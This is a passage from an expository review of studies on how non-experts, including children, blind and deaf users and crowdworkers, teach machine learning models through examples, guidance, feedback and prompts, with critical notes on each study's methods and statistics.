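| The examples should vary | 6 (0) | 0 (0) | 1 (1) |
| It needs examples of other movements | 3 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Only the children who both gave the model examples and tested it improved significantly. Children need to see the model's results to discover that five nearly identical circles are too few, and they can only change the examples if they supplied them. The children who did both also got better at explaining a smart speaker or a self-driving car, though by less.

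All ten children in that group mentioned the three ideas when they described what they had just done, but only three children mentioned examples of other movements when explaining the tennis device. The children seem to have understood such examples mainly as part of the task. Hitron and colleagues also gave prepared hints to children who got stuck, such as "The device knows only what you trained it to know", which nearly state the answer. The experiment measured what children said about training, and we don't know whether the children who explained it best also trained the best recognisers.

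Sensor recordings are harder to inspect than pictures because a bad example looks like any other wavy line. Abigail Zimmermann-Niefield and colleagues introduced soccer players to machine learning using sensors to assess their own play. With the Laboratory for Playful Computation's *ALPACA ML* toolkit, users collect sensor data on a smartphone and build a model that gives immediate feedback on, for example, a golf chip shot.

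Such a model can look reliable while measuring the wrong thing. Suppose a player records ten good passes and ten deliberately bad ones, and happens to swing faster on the good ones. A model that measures only leg speed will label the player's next few passes correctly. But it will also label a fast pass to an opponent as good, because the ankle sensor doesn't record where the ball goes. A teammate watching the ball can catch this error, but the player can't find it in the recordings.

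### What pupils learn from a classroom model

A teacher can provide harder test data than pupils would choose themselves. In *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding*, Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner (2026) studied 83 German pupils in a three-hour workshop. The pupils trained Teachable Machine to recognise 3D-printed figurines for an imaginary museum app. They swapped figurines between groups to add variety, tested their models on prepared pictures with different backgrounds and camera angles, and then retrained the models.

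Before and after, they judged statements about face recognition and ChatGPT. Their average score rose from 26.4 to 31.0 out of 51 (p < .001). The researchers also calculated how much of the possible improvement the pupils achieved:

G = (31.0 − 26.4) / (51 − 26.4) ≈ 0.19

This is a small gain. Nearly all the items were true-or-false statements, so a pupil who guessed would score about 25, and the average pupil started barely above that.

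Pupils improved on the topics they had worked on directly. More of them understood that developers have to evaluate a model, and that a model learns during training and not while people use it. They also learned that developers choose the data, though only their answers about ChatGPT showed this. The workshop did little to change beliefs about what happens inside a model. Many pupils still thought that a model stores its examples and compares new inputs with them. This belief has some basis, because the version of Teachable Machine used by the children in Dwivedi and colleagues' study did compare each picture with numerical summaries of earlier ones.

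After the workshop, however, fewer pupils than before accepted the correct statement that a text generator uses rules it has learned itself. Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop emphasised developers' decisions so much that pupils underestimated what the model learns. The study had no comparison group. It also tested pupils immediately after the workshop, so it doesn't show how much they remembered later.

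Teachers may be able to use predictions that surprise pupils. *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2026) describes this "expectation mismatch" as a key moment for learning, because it prompts people to look into the training data. The paper's classroom game deliberately produces such surprises. Pupils use clothes, props and backgrounds to make an image classifier as confident as possible in a label such as "astronaut". They can also look through the training pictures and view a heat map of the parts of the picture that most affected the prediction. In one example, the classifier labels an empty drinking glass "astronaut" with high confidence, perhaps because every astronaut in the training pictures has a round glass visor.

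The researchers have not yet evaluated what pupils learn from the game. The recordings by Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that surprise leads children to experiment, but that what they learn depends on what they change. Sandy, aged 11, changed one or two things at a time. After she traded a scarf and glasses with an adult and saw the prediction change, she concluded that the model was "clearly focusing on the glasses and the scarf". Kevin replaced whole sets of pictures, which changed the coat, the background and the light together, and he never found the cause of his later errors.

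### Photos the trainer cannot see

Blind people often know that they are holding a tin of soup but want to know which soup it is. In *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers* (2017), Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues asked eight blind people to photograph objects at home that they would like a phone to recognise. The participants chose things that are hard to tell apart by touch, such as seasoned and unseasoned breadcrumbs, and one person chose only T-shirts. Some labels were too vague to teach the phone what the object was, because the participant didn't know either. One participant, for example, labelled an object "another box of cereal".

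In the second part of the study, the same people received instructions, practiced, and then took about 30 photos of each of 15 grocery items in a laboratory. They then took about five test photos of each item. For each person, the researchers retrained the last layer of a neural network on 20 photos per item.

The blind participants' models were right 76% of the time on average, ranging from 51% to 92%. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The model trained by a sighted woman with no knowledge of machine learning reached 97%, and the one trained by a sighted researcher on the study, who knew the algorithm, reached 99.6%. This comparison is rough because it includes only two sighted people. Each person also took their own test photos, so the gap reflects how well people photographed the objects for both training and testing.

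The two least accurate models failed for different reasons. One participant held the phone high and slightly tilted, and none of their training photos of Diet Coke contained the can. This person needed to know what was in the frame. Another participant ended many training sets with unusual views, such as the top of a can, but never used those views in the test. Checking each photo on its own would not have revealed this mismatch between the training and test photos.

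Kacorri and colleagues tested whether it helps to have a sighted person take the training photos. They trained models on the two sighted people's photos and tested them on the blind participants' photos. The sighted people's photos worked better with one training photo per object, but with 20, six of the eight blind participants got higher accuracy from models trained on their own photos. People who hold a phone at an odd angle tend to do so every time, so a model trained on their own photos handles that angle better. A sighted helper may therefore be more useful for checking the photos than for taking them.

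### Describing the photos aloud

Software can do some of this checking. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) presents MYCam, an app that describes training photos to the person taking them. After each photo, the app warns if the object is cropped or too small, the photo is blurred, or a hand is visible. After 30 photos, it gives percentages for how much the object's size, the side shown and the background varied. The person can then keep the set or start again.

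Twelve blind people, three of them totally blind, used the app at home to teach it to recognize three similar bags of snacks. At the start, about 56% of photos cropped the object, and by the ninetieth photo this had fallen to about 37%. The backgrounds and the sides shown also varied more from one bag to the next (p = .022 and p = .044). Five people retook at least one set of photos, and four of their five retrained models did better on test photos pooled from all 12 participants.

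The descriptions may have helped produce these improvements, but everyone heard them, so practice alone might have produced some of the same changes. The final models were still not very accurate. They were right 65% of the time on their trainers' own test photos and 51% on the pooled ones, where guessing among three bags would score 33%. Some people also tested very little, one with only three photos.

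The descriptions were often wrong. Their correlations with a sighted researcher's judgements ranged from 0.23 to 0.57. One participant lost confidence in the app because it reported a hand that he knew was not in the photo. Ten of the 12 participants still found the descriptions useful. Some wanted advice they could act on, since a person can't work out from "cropped" which way to move the phone. The percentages were similarly hard to act on, because they show how much the photos vary but not how much they should.

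Checking also takes time. Thirty photos took 144 seconds on average, compared with 65 seconds in the 2017 study, and seven people called the process tedious. Other researchers have used sounds or vibrations to guide the camera towards the object. According to Hong and colleagues, people in one such study spent about 10 seconds on each photo but complained less about the time, perhaps because they had only one thing to get right.

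Participants had trouble working out why their models failed. Nine of the 12 saw errors, and several said they had no idea what caused them. One woman whose model was right 40% of the time said she was satisfied and that the errors were "probably my fault". She may have blamed herself too much, because the bags were hard to tell apart and the descriptions were unreliable.

### Recordings the trainer cannot hear

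Phones already offer general sound recognition, but a deaf person may want their phone to recognize their own cat or oven, or someone calling their name. In *Toward User-Driven Sound Recognizer Personalization*, Goodman, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked 14 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to record sounds for a week with a phone app. The app displayed a waveform, a graph of a recording's loudness over time.

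Participants felt most confident about sounds that were continuous, prominent and under their control, such as a running tap. Sirens were much harder because participants couldn't produce them on demand. Participants knew that their recordings should vary, but often couldn't judge whether they did, or whether a recording was typical of the real sound. A waveform can confirm that the phone recorded something loud, but can't easily show whether it was the kettle or a neighbour's drill. The week's recordings were not used to train working models, so the study doesn't show how much these difficulties would have harmed a recogniser.

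Goodman and colleagues also describe a workshop by Nakao and colleagues in which deaf participants struggled to choose training sounds because the software gave them nothing to look at. Adding a picture isn't always enough. In *Mobile Sound Recognition for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing* (2018), deaf people who tried an early app with a spectrogram, which shows how loud each pitch is over time, approved of the app overall but rated its recording and playback functions poorly.

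*SPECTRA* (Goodman, McDonnell and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete attempt so far and combines several visual checks in one system. Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people each spent about an hour teaching it five household sounds plus background noise. They collected at least 30 one-second clips of each sound and could view every clip as a waveform or a spectrogram. They could also write notes, such as "kitchen sink" or "bathroom sink", to track which variations they had recorded.

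The system also drew a three-dimensional map in which each clip was a point and similar clips lay close together. A user who saw a "tap" clip among the "phone" clips could select it, look at its waveform and remove it. The software reduced each clip's spectrogram, nearly 10,000 numbers, to three coordinates. It didn't use the features the neural network computed, so the model could still confuse two sounds that looked separate on the map.

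Goodman and colleagues found that the map and the waveforms helped people understand their recordings, spot odd clips and refine the teaching set, while the notes encouraged more varied recording. This evidence is qualitative, and the study had no comparison group working without these aids, so it can't show how much they improved the models. Most participants used hearing aids or cochlear implants, and five had some hands-on experience of machine learning. A profoundly deaf beginner might find the displays harder to interpret.

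Participants could then test the model without needing to hear, for example by turning on the tap and seeing whether "tap" appeared on the screen. This works best for the sounds that were easiest to record, because a sound that someone can't produce for a recording, such as a siren, is also one they can't produce for a test.

Another approach is to ask for fewer recordings. *ProtoSound* (2022), which drew on a survey of 472 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, presents a recogniser that learns a new sound from only a few recordings. The recogniser did well on recordings from real settings and in a field test, but Goodman and colleagues point out that its developers did not evaluate it with deaf users. Recording less saves users work, but a recording spoiled by noise, such as a passing lorry, then affects the model more.

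People can also correct a recogniser after they start using it. *AdaptiveSound* (Do, Dang and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that improves through feedback from deaf and hard-of-hearing users. Such feedback suits errors that users can discover by other means, such as a doorbell alert when nobody is at the door. Missed sounds are harder to correct, because a user who never learns that the doorbell rang can't report the error.

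## Can people be guided to teach better?

Some blind users of the photo-describing app wanted practical advice. Giving it requires knowing which examples suit the learning algorithm. Theorists have worked this out exactly for some simple algorithms, and their answers can be turned into instructions for ordinary people.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested teaching instructions in four experiments on Mechanical Turk. People taught a virtual robot to sort things into two categories. Some taught however they liked. Others followed either a rule of thumb or steps taken from an optimal algorithm.

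### Four examples for an angry face

The optimal algorithm teaches conjunctions, which are rules that require particular values of several features at once. Suppose a cartoon face has six features with two possible values each. It counts as angry if its brows rise at the outer ends and its mouth turns down, and the other four features, such as the nose and ears, don't matter. The robot considers only conjunctions and has to learn which one is correct. For each feature, the rule could require the first value, require the second or ignore the feature, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules.

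| Example | Label | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any angry face | Angry | 64 |
| 2. The same brows and mouth, with the other four features reversed | Angry | 4 |
| 3. Face 2 with its brows reversed | Not angry | 2 |
| 4. Face 2 with its mouth reversed | Not angry | 1 |

After the first face, each of the six features either must have the value shown or doesn't matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. The second face shows that four of the features are irrelevant, so the rule could involve the brows, the mouth, both or neither. The third face shows that the brows matter, and the fourth shows that the mouth does.

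If r of n features matter, the shortest lesson has

min(n + 1, r + 2)

examples, which is min(7, 4) = 4 here. (This is the teaching dimension again, for a single rule.) The n + 1 covers the case in which every feature matters. Only one face is then positive, so the second step disappears.

People who taught in their own way often changed the irrelevant features one at a time, which would take seven examples instead of four. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that these teachers treated the robot like a human pupil, who might not notice four changes at once.

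### Steps and rules of thumb

In the first experiment, 160 people each taught one of four rules about faces with 8 or 16 features. The web page highlighted the features that mattered and supplied the correct labels, so people only had to choose the faces. Those using their own method could earn a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples.

| | Own method (80 people) | Steps (80 people) |
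|---|---|---|
| Gave enough examples to determine the rule | 17 | 41 |
| Gave the shortest possible lesson | 1 | 17 |
| Average accuracy after the optimal number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The difference in accuracy is large (p < .001), and the people who followed the steps also finished sooner. But the robot answered only when all the remaining rules agreed. Otherwise it said "Not sure", which counted as an error. The figures therefore measure how often the robot could be certain. The gap might have been much smaller if the robot had guessed, since always answering "not angry" would be correct for about 75% of all faces when two features matter.

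Of the 80 people given the steps, 57 reported no problems, so at least 40 departed from the shortest lesson without reporting any difficulty. Nine had trouble understanding the instructions. The other 14 had trouble following them, always at the negative examples, where they had to restore one feature before reversing the next and remember which ones they had already reversed.

Software could remember earlier examples for people. Cakmak and Thomaz propose an interface that stores them, or a division of labour in which the person shows the two positive faces and the robot then asks about one feature at a time. The lesson would be just as short, and people would only have to do the part they found easy.

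The second experiment replaced the steps with a rule of thumb: make the positive examples as different from each other as possible, and make the negative ones almost positive. Forty people used it to teach the faces with 16 features. Their robots learned faster than those of people who had used their own method, but slower than those of people who had followed the steps. Some people didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop. When eight features mattered, people using the rule took slightly longer than people without any guidance.

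A rule of thumb is still useful when nobody knows an efficient optimal teaching algorithm. This was the case in the last two experiments, which used nearest-neighbour classifiers and 40 people each. In the third experiment, people taught a robot to recognise polar bears by colour, choosing from 50 photos. Half were told to pick varied examples that were easy to confuse with the other category. Their robots were more accurate after five photos (p = .046), but both groups' robots ended up nearly perfect. People given the rule more often chose other animals in snow, which are similar in colour to the polar bear photos. They also chose a panda, which looks like a polar bear to people but isn't similar by the classifier's colour measure.

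In the fourth experiment, people taught a classifier to tell alpha from six other Greek letters by drawing the letters with a mouse. Those who had the rule of thumb trained more accurate classifiers and took less time on average. This is better evidence of generalisation than the third experiment gave, because the test used drawings by 20 other people, whereas the third experiment's polar bear test used the same 50 photos that people had taught from.

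Without guidance, people commonly began with obvious examples, as most of Khan and colleagues' participants did when teaching a robot which objects are graspable. Cakmak and Thomaz acknowledge that such examples might be best for a different learner. Their instructions work for any concept of the right kind, but another learning algorithm may need different instructions.

### Passing on experts' habits

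For most practical models, no one has worked out an optimal lesson. An alternative is to copy people who train models often. *Using Expert Patterns in Assisted Interactive Machine Learning* (Wall, Ghorashi and Ramos, 2019) observed six experts as they built a text classifier by labelling articles and listing useful keywords. The experts first searched for clear positive examples and added random negative ones. They then labelled articles the model was unsure about, and once the model separated the categories well, they looked for articles that would "break" it. All six considered it important to check the model on unseen articles, although only one did so within the 35-minute session.

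The researchers turned these habits into 12 prompts. One suggested checking ten new predictions after every 50 labels if the model was separating the categories well. They recruited 24 novices, who watched about 15 minutes of training videos and passed a quiz. The novices then had 45 minutes to build a classifier that found travel articles among 90,000 documents. Half received the prompts. A researcher watching the screen sent the prompts according to fixed rules, but participants thought they came from the software. Three more experts did the task without prompts.

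The researchers scored the models with the F1 score, the most common form of the F-score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F-score combines two proportions, P and R. If there are 1,000 travel articles and a model labels 1,500 articles "travel", 300 of them correctly, then P is 300/1,500 = 0.2, R is 300/1,000 = 0.3 and F1 is 0.24.

| Median | Novices with prompts | Novices without prompts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
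| F1 score | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

The two groups of novices did not differ significantly in F1 score (p = .34), mental demand (p = .087), effort (p = .58) or frustration (p = .91). In the abstract, the researchers nevertheless report that the prompts made the task feel less demanding and less effortful, while in the conclusion they call the effects of guidance "statistically inconclusive". The conclusion is more reliable because the researchers compared five ratings. If the prompts had no effect and the ratings were independent, at least one of the five would still have a p-value of .087 or lower more than a third of the time.

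The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Its test statistic implies that the prompts raised F1 scores by about 0.4 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 people in each group, and this study had 12.

Wall and colleagues emphasise that the novices were not far behind the experts, but there were only three experts, and none of the groups had a good model after 45 minutes. Novices who created more groups of keywords tended to have worse models (a correlation of −0.47), probably because of overfitting. The prompts told people when to add keywords, but not how to find ones that were specific but not too narrow. One participant complained that the prompts "don't give me enough time to focus on one aspect".

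### Letting the learner choose what to practise

A prosthetic arm can use a classifier to recognise hand gestures from the electrical activity of the wearer's remaining muscles. The wearer has to produce a distinct and repeatable muscle pattern for each gesture, so training involves changing the wearer's movements as well as the model.

Sungeelee, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Teaching Strategies of a Machine Learning-based Prosthetic Arm*, compared three ways of choosing which gesture to record next: the system chose at random, the user chose, or the system chose the gesture that was hardest for it to separate from the others. The project used eight gestures, according to ISIR's page *Comparing teaching strategies for machine learning-based prosthesis control* (2023).

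Accuracy rose fastest when users chose which gesture to record, but it rose further when the system requested the gesture that was hardest to distinguish from the others. These requests also gave people a more accurate mental model, measured by how well they predicted the arm's behaviour. If the classifier confuses a pinch with a key grip, for example, and the system keeps requesting the pinch, the user can see where the problem is and try tensing different muscles. A user who chooses freely may keep recording gestures that already work.

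Software can also display the problem directly. In *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance*, Yang, Lévay and colleagues (2025) trained 12 able-bodied novices over ten sessions. One group saw each gesture as a coloured cluster of points in three dimensions, with a cursor that moved as they tensed their muscles. The other group saw a virtual arm perform the gesture the classifier recognised. Both groups could re-record any gesture that caused trouble.

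In each trial of the test, participants had 15 seconds to match the size and angle of a ring on a screen. The group that had seen the clusters completed more trials, took more direct paths and overshot less. A virtual arm shows that the classifier has confused two gestures, while the clusters also show how close the gestures are and whether tensing the muscles differently moves them apart. However, the participants wore a prosthetic hand over an intact arm, and people who have lost a hand may be less able to vary their muscle patterns.

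### Showing what the model is unsure about

A model's uncertainty can help people choose which examples to add, depending on where the uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing examples, and adding them reduces it. For example, a classifier trained only on cumin and curry should have high epistemic uncertainty about a jar of paprika. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous inputs, such as a photo so dark that the jar could hold cumin or curry, and more examples of the same kind don't reduce it.

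One way to separate them is to train several models on the same photos from different random starting points. If pᵢ is the probability of cumin according to model i, and p̄ is the average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose the average probability is 50% for both the paprika and the shadowy jar, so the total is 0.25 for each. If every model gives the shadowy jar 50%, the variance is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the models are certain that the paprika is cumin and the other half are certain that it is curry, all the uncertainty is epistemic. A single confidence score would be the same in both cases.

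Ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses, though. CREATIS's *Objectives and key references* (2026), a page about medical imaging research, recommends further tests or other sources of information for an ambiguous case, and more training data when the uncertainty is epistemic. With the jars, the person should turn on a light to resolve the ambiguity and photograph the paprika to add training data.

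*Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching* tested whether non-experts could use this distinction while training a classifier to recognise images of cards. People who relied on the uncertainty measure to choose their examples did not train significantly better classifiers, and were no better at guessing what the classifier would do. Those who used larger or more varied teaching sets improved their understanding of uncertainty. These comparisons are between people who taught in different ways, so the ones with larger sets may have been more engaged to begin with.

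Participants could tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart when they put a new card exactly where a training card had been, put different cards side by side, or put something else, such as a hand, beside or on top of a card. People can set up these simple contrasts themselves. According to the paper, people who are teaching a model may not need to see two kinds of uncertainty at all.

A measure of uncertainty also doesn't show people which example to add. Experiments with robots suggest that showing what the learner would do may help more. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner indicate which action it would choose next, which a physical robot did by looking in that direction. They found that this could improve people's teaching and their understanding of the robot.

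*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) similarly found that feedback explaining what a robot had learned helped people teach it more efficiently and predict its behaviour more accurately. But people who received the feedback did not rate their understanding higher or the mental demand lower than those who did not, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit.

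### Explaining how to choose informative tests

Experts need time to write instructions, so it would be useful if a language model could write them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried this with the strategy behind active learning, which is to pick the question whose answer rules out the most possibilities. Participants looked for a faulty part in an electrical circuit diagram, rather than training a model, and chose which test to run first. They then did the same with blocked water pipes and a search through an ordered list.

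The score for each choice depended on how evenly the test divided the possible faults. If a proportion p of the faults falls on one side, the expected information in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits. The researchers scaled the scores so that the best available test always got 1.

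The analysis covered 144 people recruited online. Forty practised without explanations, 62 read explanations generated by language models and 42 read short ones written by experts. The preregistered tests found no significant effect on any of the three tasks (p = .32, .85 and .41).

The researchers then compared subgroups. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those with expert-written explanations chose better circuit tests than those with no explanations (p = .046) or generated ones (p = .038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. For the other two tasks, the researchers found an advantage only after further dividing people by reading time and, in one case, also looking only at difficult problems. With so many ways to divide the data, some of these differences could be due to chance. Short explanations may therefore help people who are already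 doing well, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

The generated explanations showed no benefit in any subgroup, although language models used as judges had rated them above hand-written templates from earlier research. They were longer than the experts' explanations, which focused on the main decision rule. Ai and colleagues suspect that reading the generated explanations took more effort than working out the strategy from practice. The models that wrote them, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, date from early 2025, and current ones might do better. Finding out would require another trial with people, because the judges' ratings did not reliably predict what people would learn.

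### Better models or more compliant teachers?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two pieces of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward rule from their choices by assuming something about how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of changing the assumption to fit people.

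Suppose a delivery van loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. Route B goes three moves towards the destination and picks up none.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned so far (partial return) | −1 | −3 |
| Best possible final total | 41 | 45 |
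| Points lost through bad decisions (regret) | 4 | 0 |

An algorithm that assumes people compare partial returns applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to the difference between the returns, which gives an 88% chance that a person will choose A. An algorithm that assumes people compare regrets puts the chance at 2%. If someone chooses B because it gets closer to the destination, the first algorithm will infer their values incorrectly.

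The researchers first showed about 40 people per group either the partial return or the regret of each route, and people's choices moved towards the measure they saw (p < .01). This was only a proof of concept, because displaying either measure requires the true reward rule, which the algorithm is supposed to discover. The researchers then taught ten people per group to calculate one of the two measures. Both groups' choices again matched the measure they were taught more closely than the choices of people without the lesson did (p < .01). These tests compared individual choices, and each person made about 50, so the tests may overstate how certain the result is.

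Conforming to the assumption did not always produce a better reward rule. When people were trained to use regret, the algorithm more often learned near-optimal behaviour from their choices. Training people to use partial return led to comparatively poor results, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training helped. They attribute the poor results to an identifiability problem, in which different reward rules can explain the same choices. For example, adding two points to every move raises both routes' partial returns equally, so people's choices stay the same. But each move now earns a point, so the van could collect points forever by driving around.

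Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their choices towards partial return (p < .05). Asking another nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move their choices towards regret. Both wordings led to better reward rules than the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?"

When the researchers trained people on the delivery task and then collected their choices in a different game, the lesson on partial return carried over but the one on regret did not, perhaps because it was tiring. Yet untrained people's choices fitted the regret assumption better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return assumption. So it may be easier to change the algorithm's assumption than to retrain its users.

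Conformity was less of a concern with the angry faces because the researchers had fixed the correct rule in advance. Guidance changed how people taught the rule, and the researchers could check whether the robot had learned it. A preference has no separate correct answer to check against. If training people changes what they pay attention to, the algorithm may fit their choices better and still learn something they don't want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check for this only because they had told participants which outcomes were worth points.

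Even a correct lesson can be too closely tailored to one learner. The four faces are enough only if the robot considers just conjunctions and receives no wrong labels. A single wrong label would make this robot discard the true rule, and a neural network would need many more examples. People who teach the shortest lesson lose the repetition that might have protected them from these problems.

Some guidance also requires the software to have the answer that the person is supposed to provide. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), arrows on a screen show the correct movement beside the one the user has just made. If the software already has the correct movement, the robot hardly needs a human teacher for that task, so the arrows are useful only as practice for tasks where the software doesn't have the answer. There is some evidence that such practice works.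 In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), people taught a robot one skill, had a guided session on another, and then returned to the first. The results suggest that a single guided session improved their teaching of the first skill, even though the guidance didn't cover it.

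## How do people teach when they can use instructions as well as examples?

Most people in the studies so far could give a learner only one or two kinds of input, such as photos or rewards. In *Humans Teaching Robots*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) at the University of Arizona let 44 non-expert students mix several kinds freely. The students taught a simulated unmanned aircraft to find every cargo boat in a stretch of water, take a radiation reading of each and produce a report.

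Participants could label boats on a map, demonstrate a procedure, give feedback with happy or frowning faces, and test the aircraft by asking it to do something. They also had a chat box for anything the other tools could not express. Each person taught for at least 20 minutes.

A hidden person controlled the aircraft while the teachers believed they were teaching a capable machine, an arrangement called a Wizard of Oz study. The results therefore show how people would teach a very able learner, but not how well any algorithm would learn from their teaching.

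### Tidy and untidy teachers

Kaochar and colleagues sorted the 44 teachers by how organised their sessions were.

| Style | Share | How they taught |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 16% | Labelled boats with the labelling tool, marked clearly where each procedure began and ended, and tested only what they had taught |
| Semi-structured | 50% | Tested what they had taught, but labelled some boats only indirectly |
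| Free-style | 34% | Tested things before teaching them, labelled some boats indirectly, and left it unclear where procedures began and ended |

Most sessions began with labelling, and testing became more common as they went on. Teachers often taught something, tested it and then gave feedback. One teacher demonstrated how to fly to a cargo boat, asked the aircraft to do the same at a different location, and rewarded it with a happy face when it succeeded. Changing the location tested whether the aircraft could generalise. Many of the crowdworkers who photographed household objects never tested for generalisation.

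In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (2011), an earlier paper on the first 12 people to use the interface, participants gave 62.5% of their feedback in the last third of the session and only 7.5% in the first, but spread their demonstrations and labels evenly. The researchers concluded that feedback is most useful for fine-tuning behaviour that people have already taught in other ways. The timing may depend on the task, because in *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback*, 58 participants with a limited budget of inputs for teaching a simulated robot arm tended to give feedback earlier than demonstrations.

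The researchers had offered the chat box only as a last resort, so the teachers' rare use of it doesn't mean that people dislike teaching in words. In a pilot study, six teachers who could type whatever they liked mixed definitions, rules, commands and praise, and some called the same object a "block", a "box" and a "cube". In another pilot, with a small physical robot, two teachers whose robot could not reply gave it step-by-step orders, much like a program. Three others, whose robot could choose from a few set replies such as "I didn't understand", asked it more questions and ran more small tests. Five people are very few, but the difference suggests that how people instruct a machine depends on how it answers.

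A hidden human could make sense of all this, but Torres Peralta, Kaochar and colleagues (2011) ran into difficulties when they tried to interpret the 44 transcripts automatically in *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction*. For example, a teacher might mark the end of a procedure called "scan boat" and only then turn on the radiation sensor. A person would realise that turning on the sensor is part of the procedure, but a program that relies on the markers would learn to scan boats with the sensor off.

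### Prompting and training

Large language models can fill many such gaps because they have learned from enormous amounts of text how people usually express themselves. Someone who wants to hide abusive comments can write "remove comments that insult other people", and the model can apply this without any labelled examples. The text that the person writes is called a prompt, and it may contain instructions alone or instructions with a few examples.

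Prompting and training change different things. Let x be a comment and θ the model's weights. A trained classifier computes its answer as

answer = f(x; θ)

The person adds to the teaching set, and the algorithm changes θ. A prompted model computes

answer = f(p, x; θ)

where p is the prompt. The person changes p, and θ stays the same.

Prompting does not train the model, so by a strict definition it is not interactive machine learning. It still belongs in the same discussion because the non-expert does much the same thing in both cases. They give some input, see what the model now does and respond, usually without knowing how the model works inside. Only they can fully judge whether the model is behaving as they want.

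Prompting a language model differs from training a classifier in how the input affects the model. Training moves a classifier's weights towards fitting its labelled examples, and the classifier keeps what it learned. An example in a prompt is only more text for the model to process, and the model returns to its usual behaviour once the prompt is removed. A classifier also starts with no information about what its teacher means by "remove", while a language model already has a meaning for "insult", which may not be the teacher's. The same prompt can also produce different responses on different attempts, and a slight change of wording may change the output, according to *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's point of view.

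In the example of the cumin and curry jars, a person using a model that accepts both pictures and text could write "ignore the background" instead of photographing both jars in both places. This would save a round of photos if the model follows the instruction, but the only way to check is still to test it with the cumin by the stove.

### Three ways to filter comments

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) directly compared teaching with instructions to teaching with examples. They asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral and that they wanted to remove unwanted comments. Each person first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" according to their own taste, and these became that person's test set.

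Everyone then built a filter in three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- Labels. The person marked more comments, which the software selected by active learning, and a naive Bayes classifier learned from them.
- Rules. The person listed words and phrases, and could combine them or add exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases and caught variant spellings.
- Prompts. The person described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they wished, and a GPT-4 model from November 2023 applied the description.

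The researchers saved each filter every 30 seconds and scored it on that person's test set. Precision is the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed, and recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. The F1 score combines the two. The table gives the average differences after 15 minutes, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

| | Prompts minus labels | Prompts minus rules | Rules minus labels |
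|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | +0.07 | −0.02 | +0.10* |
| Recall | +0.21* | +0.23* | −0.03 |
| F1 score | +0.14* | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Prompts had the best F1 score, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. People wanted to remove 35 of their 100 test comments on average, and recall was 0.23 higher with prompts than with rules, so prompts caught about eight more unwanted comments. Since accuracy was the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep, as the last row reflects.

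Whether this is an improvement depends on the person. One participant said that seeing unwanted content was far worse than missing a post, so would presumably prefer the prompts. Another did not want to end up in an "echo chamber" and would rather put up with some unpleasant comments.

When people ranked the three methods for use in real life, none was significantly more popular than the others. Labelling was significantly less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other two. Prompting required people to read the fewest comments (53 on average, compared with 127 for rules and 133 for labels), which matters when many of them are abusive. Some people liked rules because they could see exactly why a comment had disappeared.

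In the experiment, the prompts went to a large language model and the labels to a much simpler classifier, so part of the difference in recall may come from the models rather than the kind of input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other pairings, such as a learning algorithm trained on people's rules.

### Why the best start was hard to improve

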